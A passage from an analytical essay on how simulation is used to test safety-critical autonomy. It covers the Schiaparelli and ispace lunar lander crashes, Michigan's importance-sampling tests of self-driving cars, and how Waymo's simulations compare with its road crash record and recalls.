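| Wrong model | Schiaparelli's parachute, whose simulated area did not oscillate | Comparison with wind-tunnel data or with JPL's model |
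| Right model, too narrow a range | Schiaparelli's control software, which nobody ran with a badly wrong attitude | Deliberate worst cases, including failed and saturated sensors |
| Test made obsolete by a later change | Hakuto-R's landings on Lacus Somniorum | New runs along the route to Atlas |

After Schiaparelli crashed, engineers fed the erroneous data into simulations of its control system, and ESA reports that these clearly reproduced the lander's behaviour. This is evidence that the control software was modelled well enough. The simulator could have shown the crash beforehand, but nobody had given it those inputs.

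Hakuto-R's tests also covered too narrow a range, because they did not include the rim. But they may have been adequate when ispace ran them. Asked whether the lander could have touched down at the original site, Ujiie told Quartz and other reporters that it might have, though he called the question very hypothetical. If he is right, the test results became poor evidence only when ispace moved the landing site to Atlas.

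This makes obsolete tests hard to spot. The old runs still show safe landings, and the software change that usually prompts regression testing has not happened. To catch the problem, a team has to record what each result depends on, such as the site, the route and the sensors, and check that record whenever something changes. In this case, the terrain at the new site caused a larger jump in measured altitude than the filter allowed.

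Such a record would not have helped with Schiaparelli's parachute, because its model had been wrong from the start.

### Management or simulation?

There is good evidence for blaming both crashes on bad management rather than bad simulation. Tolker-Nielsen describes a project that was constantly short of money and gave up its backup avionics partway through. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and the rush to meet one encouraged shortcuts in how the lander would handle faults. The project also accepted the inertial unit without measuring the flag. ispace changed its landing site late for commercial reasons and did not test the change properly.

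We can test this explanation by imagining better managers with the same simulators. In Hakuto-R's case, they would probably have prevented the crash. If ispace's managers had insisted on simulating the landing again after the site changed, the simulated lander would have stopped high above Atlas, and the team would have had time to change the filter.

The explanation is only partly right for Schiaparelli. A stricter acceptance test would have revealed how long the flag lasted and would probably have saved the lander, but the parachute model would still have been wrong. The project also cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test. Paying for that test would have given false reassurance, because the inquiry found that a subsonic drop would not have revealed the problem forces, which appear at supersonic speeds.

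Even if management was to blame, the fault still lay in the simulation campaign, because a campaign includes choosing which runs to do and deciding when old results no longer apply. Anyone who used the simulated landings at Lacus Somniorum to judge the chances of landing in Atlas was relying on the wrong evidence.

### What changed, and ispace's second crash

The Schiaparelli inquiry made 16 recommendations, eight general and eight specific to ESA's planned 2020 Mars landing. They included worst-case analysis alongside Monte Carlo runs, models validated by the companies that supply the equipment, and onboard checks to reject a negative altitude. The inquiry also suggested that JPL review the new parachute model, which the project had based on Schiaparelli's. Tolker-Nielsen reports that ESA and its contractors had already drawn up plans that largely matched this advice. But the Russian-built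 lander for the 2020 mission never flew, so no landing has shown whether the changes worked.

ispace promised to simulate a wider range of conditions, model the terrain more specifically and settle the landing site earlier. Its second lander, Resilience, began its descent on 6 June 2025, also from 100 km, towards a plain in Mare Frigoris. This time the rangefinder did not deliver valid readings until the lander was about 1 km up, and the lander could not slow down enough. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that ispace lost contact at 193 metres, with the lander travelling at 42 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow by about 4.6 metres per second every second, nearly three times the acceleration due to lunar gravity.

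ispace (2025) blames the rangefinder hardware and rules out the guidance software. The company's officials said that the software fixes made after the first crash had worked, according to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025). The immediate cause was therefore different. The first lander discarded correct readings, while the second did not get valid ones in time.

The testing was similar, though. After the first crash, Ujiie said the company did not need to modify the hardware, Deccan Herald reported. But the second lander carried a different rangefinder because the vendor had discontinued the earlier model, Mehta (2025) explains in *Moon Monday #228*. The first flight had shown that the old rangefinder worked during a real descent, but this evidence did not apply to its replacement. ispace did test its landing sensors at several Moon-like sites on Earth. It concluded that the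 rangefinder probably either deteriorated during the flight or had never performed as well as expected. Better ground tests might have exposed a weak instrument but could easily have missed one that deteriorated later. Mehta suggests checking the rangefinder in space before the descent, as India did with its Chandrayaan 3 lander, though he accepts that the lower orbit this might require could have been too risky for Resilience.

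ispace expected to spend up to 1.5 billion yen more on choosing and testing landing sensors for its next two missions. It also set up a review with twelve members, eight of whom it counted as external. Those eight included one of its own outside directors and a manager from Draper, so the review was less independent than the number suggests. ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations, among them more resources for testing, better selection of vendors and better handling of faults on board. The company responded by combining testing and flight operations in one unit and creating a committee to assess technical risks independently of management strategy. It is also installing terrain-relative navigation, which locates a lander by matching the ground below to a map. With such a system, software could predict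 the jump in measured altitude at a crater rim instead of treating it as a fault.

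## Measuring rare crashes: the Michigan accelerated driving tests

ESA and ispace each had a crash to learn from. Developers of self-driving cars may wait much longer for a comparable lesson, because serious crashes are rare even when people drive. About one person dies on American roads for every 90 million miles driven. Miles are easier to accumulate in simulation, but if the simulated traffic is realistic, serious crashes are rare there too. Researchers at the University of Michigan address this by simulating drivers who make dangerous mistakes far more often than real people do, then correcting the crash count for the exaggeration.

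### How many miles are enough

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below *F*, testers must drive until that chance falls to 5 per cent:

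(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

In 2013, US traffic deaths occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The answer has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, puts the latest full-year rate at 1.10. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's national figure of 1.02 for January to June, though the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year.

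| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (early estimate) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026 (early estimate) | 1.02 | 294 million |

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. A single death during the test would raise the first figure from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent, rather than showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. The software would change many times in that period, so most of the miles would have been driven with versions no longer in use.

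Less serious events are easier to measure. For injuries, which are reported at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, the same formula gives a requirement of about 4 million miles without an injury. But a car that has few minor crashes could still have an unusually high share of deadly crashes. A company with a large fleet, such as Waymo, can drive enough real miles, but only once its cars are on public roads.

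Simulation avoids that risk, but plain simulation wastes most of its computation on uneventful driving. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this happens because dangerous situations are rare and also depend on too many variables (every road user's position, speed and next move) for testers to simply list them.

### Importance sampling

Suppose that a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million. If testers run *N* ordinary trips and count the crashes, the relative error of their estimate is about

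1 / √(*cN*)

where *c* is the probability of a crash. For an error of 10 per cent they need about 100 million trips, which should produce about 100 crashes.

Importance sampling gives the same precision with far fewer trips. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a sequence of traffic events *x* occurs in ordinary traffic. Testers draw trips from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), in which hard situations are more common. They count each crash as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) of a crash, a number called its weight. If a crash is 100,000 times more likely under *q* than in ordinary traffic, its weight is 0.00001.

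If *q* produces crashes on 10 per cent of trips and every crash has this weight, the estimated crash probability is 0.1 × 0.00001, which gives the correct value of one in a million. The relative error is now √(0.9 / 0.1*N*), or 3/√*N*, so 900 trips, including about 90 crashes, are enough to bring it down to 10 per cent.

The difficulty is in choosing *q*. The car might also have a second, less common type of crash, with an ordinary probability of one in 10 million, that *q* makes only 1,000 times more likely. It would turn up about once in 10,000 trips, so a test of 900 trips would probably miss it and give an estimate slightly too low. If it did turn up, that one crash would have a weight of 0.001 and would more than double the estimate. The average over many repeated tests would still be right, which is what statisticians mean when they call the method unbiased, but the estimate from a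 single test may be far off. If *q* never produces some type of crash, the estimate leaves it out however long the test lasts.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the Michigan group builds *q* one moment at a time. For example, if a simulated driver would ordinarily run a red light with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the test might raise this to 1 in 100. If the driver runs the light, the software multiplies the trip's weight by 0.00001/0.01, or 0.001. If the driver stops, it multiplies the weight by 0.99999/0.99, or about 1.01. The weight of the whole trip is the product of all these factors.

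Changing many drivers at once would make the weights vary widely, so the estimate would depend on a few heavily weighted crashes. The group therefore changes only one driver at any moment. For each nearby driver, the software multiplies the probability that a real driver would make each possible manoeuvre by the probability that it would then cause a crash with the car under test, and adds up the results. It picks the driver with the highest total and makes that driver's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others drive normally.

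The probability of causing a crash depends on how the tested car would react, which outside testers don't know, so the group uses a model of a human driver instead. This is a weak point, because a self-driving car may fail where a person would cope easily, and the software may not classify such moments as dangerous. The method therefore mixes the dangerous manoeuvres with ordinary driving so that unexpected types of crash can still occur.

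### The 2023 tests

In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to control the dangerous drivers. They used reinforcement learning, the same general method that trained the CubeSat's controller. They trained the network to make the crash-rate estimate vary as little as possible from test to test. A network trained only to cause crashes might learn to ram the car at every opportunity. Real drivers almost never do this, so those crashes would have tiny weights and add little to the estimate.

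Ordinary reinforcement learning works badly here. A simulated trip may contain thousands of time steps, of which only a handful affect whether the car crashes. If the algorithm adjusts the network after every step, random variation from the other steps obscures the useful information. Feng and colleagues removed the steps in which nothing dangerous was happening and trained the network on what remained. They call this dense reinforcement learning because the remaining data contain more useful information per step.

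They then tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, at Mcity, the university's imitation town in Ann Arbor, and on a motorway track at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti. The car was alone on each track, but its software received data about virtual cars around it. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) calls this mixed reality, and others call it augmented reality. It is a form of LVC testing, with a live vehicle and constructive traffic.

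Feng and colleagues claim that their method is between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. In their two simulation results, it was about 2,000 and about 100,000 times faster. The university's article gives a factor of 1,000 in the headline, but the text gives a 99.99 per cent cut in test miles, which is a factor of 10,000.

The 100,000-fold speed-up compares two ways of estimating how often a car crashes in the same simulated traffic. Importance sampling finds the simulated crash rate sooner, but the speed-up doesn't show whether that rate is right. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is based on deaths in real traffic, so dividing it by 100,000 doesn't show that 2,750 miles on a track can prove a car safe.

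### What the later studies added

The group has since extended the method from particular settings to whole trips through a town. *TeraSim* (2025) describes the open-source simulator the group built for this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used it to test a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, with six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps, each with new random traffic, and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about three recorded crashes per million miles, so Autoware's estimated rate was about a thousand times higher.

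This result is more informative about Autoware than about the method. At one crash every 330 miles, testers could have collected 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic. At 25 miles per hour, thirty computers running in real time could finish those roughly 1,300 hours of driving in under two days. Importance sampling matters most for cars about as safe as people, because collecting 100 crashes would take 33 million miles, and the 2026 test does not show how well the method works on such a car.

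The test was more useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that was edging in, hit a software error and stopped for good. Its developers fixed the error after the team reported it. Autoware also kept going in roundabouts when it had right of way, even if another driver was plainly not going to stop. At a green light, it stopped in the middle of a junction to avoid a car on the crossing road, because its prediction software did not account for the other car's red light.

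The same study tested Autoware on 14 driving skills, and one collision in any trial meant failing that skill. Autoware passed six. When pedestrians crossed away from a marked crossing, it had a collision in 79 per cent of trials. Each pass relies on the assumption that a car which copes with one situation will also cope with very similar ones, so a few dozen cases can represent them all. The roundabout fault is a good reason to doubt this, because it appeared when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other but not when their positions were slightly different.

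Liu and colleagues also ran Autoware in a real Lincoln on the Mcity track, again among virtual cars, and saw crashes that they describe as consistent with the simulation. They report no crash rate from the track, so the comparison is a loose one. The virtual drivers were also the same in both places. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the simulator models the car adequately, and no evidence that it models other drivers adequately. In both tests the team gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users instead of making it detect them, so neither test covers mistakes in perception. (A Tesla, which did have to rely on its own cameras, passed all ten of the trials the team gave it with a dummy car and a dummy child.)

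All this work comes from the Michigan group and its collaborators, several of whom also wrote the 2023 paper, so it extends the earlier result but doesn't independently replicate it. An outside team could check the result more convincingly by building its own traffic model and testing the same version of Autoware. If the two teams' crash rates differed by a factor of ten, much of the precision in each would be of little use.

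### Searching for failures without counting them

Developers who only want to find faults to fix don't need a crash rate. They can use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm controls parts of the simulation, such as a pedestrian's movement or the noise in a sensor, and searches for a sequence of events that makes the car crash. The algorithm scores higher when the events are more likely, so a crash with a pedestrian who steps out at walking pace while the sensor is slightly wrong scores higher than one with a pedestrian who sprints into the side of the car. Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to road vehicles in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

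The search alone does not show how often the car will crash. Suppose it finds a crash with a probability of one in 10 million per trip. The overall crash rate is one in 10 million if that is the only way the car can crash, but about one in 10,000 if there are a thousand other ways, all about as likely. The search gives much the same result in both cases. It can still help with measurement, because testers who know how a car fails can choose a *q* that produces those failures often, and then use weights to estimate their rate.

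Some researchers doubt that developers could ever replace such estimates with a proof that the car always behaves correctly. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on who else is at the junction and how people weigh a broken rule against a collision. The paper instead proposes estimating the probability that the car comes dangerously close to another road user under normal traffic conditions.

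### When the simulated drivers are wrong

Importance sampling reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a wrong traffic model. For example, a car that would crash on one real trip in a million might be tested among simulated drivers who brake more readily than real ones and so avoid half of those crashes. A test of 900 trips might give a rate of 0.5 per million, with a standard error of 0.05. A test of 90,000 trips would reduce the standard error to 0.005, but the estimate would still be half the true rate.

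The weights can also make an error in the model harder to avoid, since they depend directly on the model's figures for rare behaviour. In the red-light example, the simulator assumed a driver runs the light once in 100,000 times. If real drivers do so once in 50,000, every crash of that type has half the weight it should have. There is also the least evidence for these figures. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that recordings of everyday driving often contain only typical behaviour. They tried to fill the gap with a theory of how people make decisions with limited attention and information. This is reasonable, but the theory needs checking too.

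The Michigan group causes crashes in its simulation by making the simulated drivers inattentive. At each time step, a driver has a small chance of failing to notice one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The team adjusts the chances of different kinds of human error and reruns the simulation until the mix of crashes matches official records. In the finished simulation, human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021.

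Liu and colleagues say that this confirms the simulator's fidelity. I would put less weight on it, because the team had already adjusted the drivers to fit crash records, and a model usually reproduces the results it was fitted to. The target is also questionable. The Michigan figure covers the whole state, including motorways and country roads, whereas Mcity is mostly junctions and roundabouts, where I would expect more crashes per mile. Many minor crashes also never reach official records. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would raise the national rate from 190 crashes per 100 million miles to 382. If the simulator counts every bump, as it seems to, matching the official rate would make its drivers too careful.

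Simulated drivers could match the real crash rate perfectly and still contain errors that cancel out. They might look away less often than real people but brake more weakly when they notice a hazard, and still crash into each other at the right rate. If a self-driving car stops without warning in front of one of them, the result depends mostly on how hard that driver brakes, so the errors no longer cancel.

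### Checking against near misses

Near misses offer a better check because they are far more common than crashes. If a junction has one crash every five months and a thousand times as many near misses, a month of recording would produce about 200 near misses, enough to measure their rate to within about 7 per cent, but probably no crashes.

To count near misses, researchers need a definition that works for both recordings and simulations. Time to collision is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing it. A car 10 metres behind another and gaining at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Post-encroachment time, used where paths cross, is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it. Liu and colleagues use both measures to judge how cautiously a self-driving car behaves, and researchers can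 also apply them to the simulated people around it.

To run this check, a team would use sensors to record every road user at a real junction, as the Michigan group already does in Ann Arbor and Detroit. It would then simulate the same junction with the same volume of traffic and compare how often each value of these measures occurs, especially the very small ones. The data for this comparison should come from weeks, or whole junctions, that the team did not use to build the model. Researchers can also fit a curve to the near misses, extend it to a time of zero, where a near miss becomes a crash, and compare the predicted number of crashes with the crash records. The 2026 study checks its simulated traffic against crashes only. It shows that simulated speeds, traffic density and waiting times at lights vary widely, but has no real data to compare them with.

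A simulator could produce the right number of near misses and still get crashes wrong if its drivers were too good at avoiding collisions, so it is also worth comparing how simulated and real drivers respond to danger. To grade the difficulty of one of its skill tests, the Michigan group took 11,701 cases of a car cutting in, all from a public driving dataset, and looked at how hard people braked. Another team could put simulated drivers in the same positions and check whether they brake as late and as hard as the real ones did, which would directly reveal any that brake too readily.

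Recordings of traffic with only human drivers cannot show how people behave around a self-driving car. Autoware overreacted in 81 per cent of trials when a car cut in, and the driver behind it would have had to respond to braking that few human drivers would attempt. Researchers need recordings of traffic that includes self-driving cars to find out whether real drivers cope with such braking as well as simulated drivers do.

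## Waymo's simulations compared with its record on the road

Unlike the Michigan group, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its own fleet against which to check its simulated crash rates. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company says its software has driven billions of miles in simulation. On city streets the cars crash much less often than human drivers do. But between September 2025 and November 2026 they drove past stopped school buses, blocked streets during a power cut and entered closed freeway lanes. The problems with school buses and closed lanes continued after Waymo released fixes for them.

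### When the car departs from the recording

Waymo's engineers can run changed software on recordings of old drives but, as with any replay, the recorded road users cannot respond to it.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company used simulation to test whether a car would have crashed if its test driver had not taken over from the software. Engineers started the software from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, gave it the recorded sensor data and simulated where the car would have gone. They then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, they simulated that road user's behaviour as well.

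An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Suppose the test driver kept going at 10 metres per second, with another car 15 metres behind at the same speed, but the software would have braked to a stop at 4 metres per second squared. The simulated Waymo stops after 12.5 metres. The recorded car behind it keeps going, because the real Waymo did not brake, and the two cars overlap after 2.75 seconds.

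Few real drivers would do that. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops about 9 metres short, but one who takes two seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared hits the Waymo at about 14 mph. Once the software departs from the recording, whether there is a crash depends on the model of the other driver.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a model of "nominal" human behaviour, which Waymo based on published research and its own studies. The model is a sensible starting point, but a nominal driver lacks the lapses of attention that the Michigan group gave its simulated drivers.

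Simulated drivers can also be too aggressive. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares real crashes with those from several scenario generators. In real crashes, drivers brake harder as the collision approaches. In two of the generators, LD-scene and Strive, they mostly accelerate into the car under test. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking. Tuning a robotaxi against accelerating drivers may make it good at dodging attacks without helping it avoid crashes caused by other drivers' ordinary mistakes.

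### Testing each release

Engineers can turn one recorded encounter into many by changing details such as a cyclist's speed or the size of a gap, then test every new version of the software on all of them. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports a set of more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo took most of them from its driving data and from a systematic search for relevant situations. To check that the set covered enough, the team looked at simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers on the road.

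Waymo compared each release with the previous one and with a reference model of how a driver should behave. In one case the new software braked earlier than the old and had more simulated collisions. In the comparison with the reference model, though, the paper reports only one additional collision, partly because the car's new behaviour also changed the time at which the reference driver began evasive action. The release still met the acceptance criteria, and Waymo made no further changes.

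That may have been the right decision, since the new behaviour was more cautious. But it means a release can pass with more simulated collisions than its predecessor, so much depends on who sets the criteria and how.

As well as testing new software in simulation, Waymo drove it on public roads with a test driver on board and simulated only the moments when the driver took over. From this it estimated a collision rate to compare with that of human drivers. In 2020 the company said that neither simulation nor real driving could justify a release by itself.

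### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

Waymo also used simulation to estimate what its software would have done in human drivers' crashes. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in the place of a human driver. In some runs the software replaced the driver who started the conflict, for example by running a red light, and in others it replaced the driver who had to respond. The company reported that its software avoided most of the crashes.

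The two roles deserve different weight. Software that obeys speed limits and red lights will hardly ever start such a crash, which is clear without an elaborate simulation. The responding role is a harder test, although even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a light. Waymo has judged this role against a model of an attentive human driver, a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or distracted.

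Waymo wrote the software, ran the simulator and supplied the model of the attentive driver. A small change to that model's reaction time could alter how good the software looks, and outsiders could not rerun the cases. The cases were also crashes that human drivers had, so they cannot include mistakes that only a robotaxi makes. That limit would remain even if an independent laboratory repeated the work.

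A crash in January 2026 shows how judgments of Waymo's safety can depend on what its cars are compared with. A Waymo hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. According to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, Waymo said the car had slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a considerably higher speed.

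This may be true, but the comparison begins when the child appears. NHTSA is also investigating whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time. Braking takes away a fixed amount of the *square* of the speed over a given distance. If the car slowed from 17 mph to 6, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped it from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph.

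A car approaching at 15 mph would therefore have stopped before it reached the child, all else being equal. A driver model that starts at 17 mph cannot show the effect of a slower approach, however accurate its reactions are.

### A simulator that invents its scenes

Reconstructions and replays start from real events, but the Waymo World Model, which the company announced in February 2026, can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

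Waymo built the simulator on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce both camera images and the output of its cars' lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, rearrange the road and the other road users, or type a description of the weather they want. They can also feed in an ordinary dashcam video and get back the scene as a Waymo car's sensors would record it.

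The World Model also addresses a visual problem with replay. Some simulators rebuild a recorded street from its images, and the rebuilt images break down when the simulated car strays far from the original route, because no camera recorded the street from there. Waymo (2026) says that its model keeps such views realistic and consistent. The model fills in what the cameras did not record, and a realistic guess may still be wrong. If a parked van hid a doorway during the original drive, the model has to invent what is behind the van, and an empty doorway could look as convincing as one with a child running out of it.

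The lidar output raises a similar doubt, because ordinary videos contain no lidar measurements. The model's lidar picture of an elephant must therefore come from what it learned about more common objects. Waymo published no measurements of how well the model's output matches the real world. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluation.

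Waymo may have such results internally, and a basic test would not be hard to design. Engineers could take recorded drives that were not used to train the model, generate the same scenes, and run the driving software on both versions. If the software detects a pedestrian at 60 metres in the real data and at 80 metres in the generated data, the simulator makes detection too easy. Developers of learned video models for robot arms need the same comparison.

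### The crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with police-reported crashes among human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The company publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts below are calculated from those figures. The intervals are rough and are calculated with the Poisson distribution, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so they are somewhat too narrow.

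| Outcome over 271.3 million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The injury figure for human drivers includes a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

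An outside analysis found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. By the same rough method, the 95 per cent interval for this reduction is 59 to 75 per cent. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than among human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

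Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, far above the IIHS's 35 per cent. The IIHS also counted minor crashes and covered fewer miles, so both could be right. Still, the result depends so much on which crashes are counted that a single figure is a poor summary for the city.

Raw crash counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

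Waymo's record agrees with the Chandler reconstructions in direction, and to some extent in detail. Its injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96 per cent below the human benchmark, but rear-end crashes were only 48 per cent below it. That is roughly what to expect if the software rarely starts a conflict and can do little about a driver behind it. This is only loose support for the simulations. A proper test would compare the crash rate predicted for a particular release with that release's later crash rate, but the published figures combine many releases.

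The total distance is also close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths and serious injuries. The benchmarks do not cover freeways, where several of the fleet's worst failures in 2026 happened.

### School buses: a fault that arrived with an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it finishes loading. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses.

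NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's account. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

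Regression tests are meant to catch this sort of fault. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests that the August release passed, but there are at least three possible reasons they missed it. The tests may not have included the scenario. They may have included it with a simulated bus that did not trigger the new prediction. Or they may have checked only whether the car stopped, not whether it stayed stopped, in which case a simulation that ended five seconds after the car stopped would have counted as a success.

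Waymo sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the cars now performed better than human drivers in this respect. But NHTSA reported when it returned to the issue in November 2026 that most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

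Some of these later incidents may have had other causes, so they don't necessarily mean that the correction failed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes one of these incidents, in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

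Software-in-the-loop tests would miss this if they assumed that the agent always answers correctly. To measure how often agents answer incorrectly, Waymo would need human-in-the-loop tests with real agents, real video and the time pressure of an ordinary shift. Waymo did not disclose in its filings or statements whether it had run any.

Five human drivers passed the same bus. Peña's standard is being better than human drivers, which is a strong claim about injuries but may be a weak one about stopped school buses, because so many people pass them illegally.

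### The power cut: a fault in the fleet

On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power, and Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. Waymo had anticipated dark lights, and its cars treat them as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) and related statements, the cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that the agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

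Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. At 90 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 120, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to answer. This fault appears only in a simulation that includes the whole fleet, the agents and the jammed streets. A test of one car at one dark junction would pass every time, because nothing is wrong with any individual car.

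Stanford's Center for Internet and Society makes a similar point about the recovery. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents released them mattered, and a system that treats each car as independent may not be able to work out the right order.

Here the individual scenario was present, but the fleet-wide one was either missing or badly modelled, and Waymo has not published which. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo responded with an update that lets cars cross dark junctions "more decisively" and with changes to its emergency procedures. Fewer requests should shorten the queue, but they also mean fewer checks on the cars' decisions, so the update needs testing for wrong decisions at single junctions as well as for delays across the city.

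### Floods, a hidden police officer and closed lanes

When Waymo announced the World Model, it showed scenes that included a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. About ten weeks later, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit slowed down for floodwater but then drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car may detect a flooded lane on a faster road and slow down but fail to stop.

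The car had noticed the water, so a more realistic picture of a flood would probably not have helped. Either nobody had tested the response at that speed, or slowing down was enough to pass the test. A test in a cul-de-sac, where cars already drive slowly, would be unlikely to reveal the fault. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, on the day of the incident, restricted where they could drive in bad weather.

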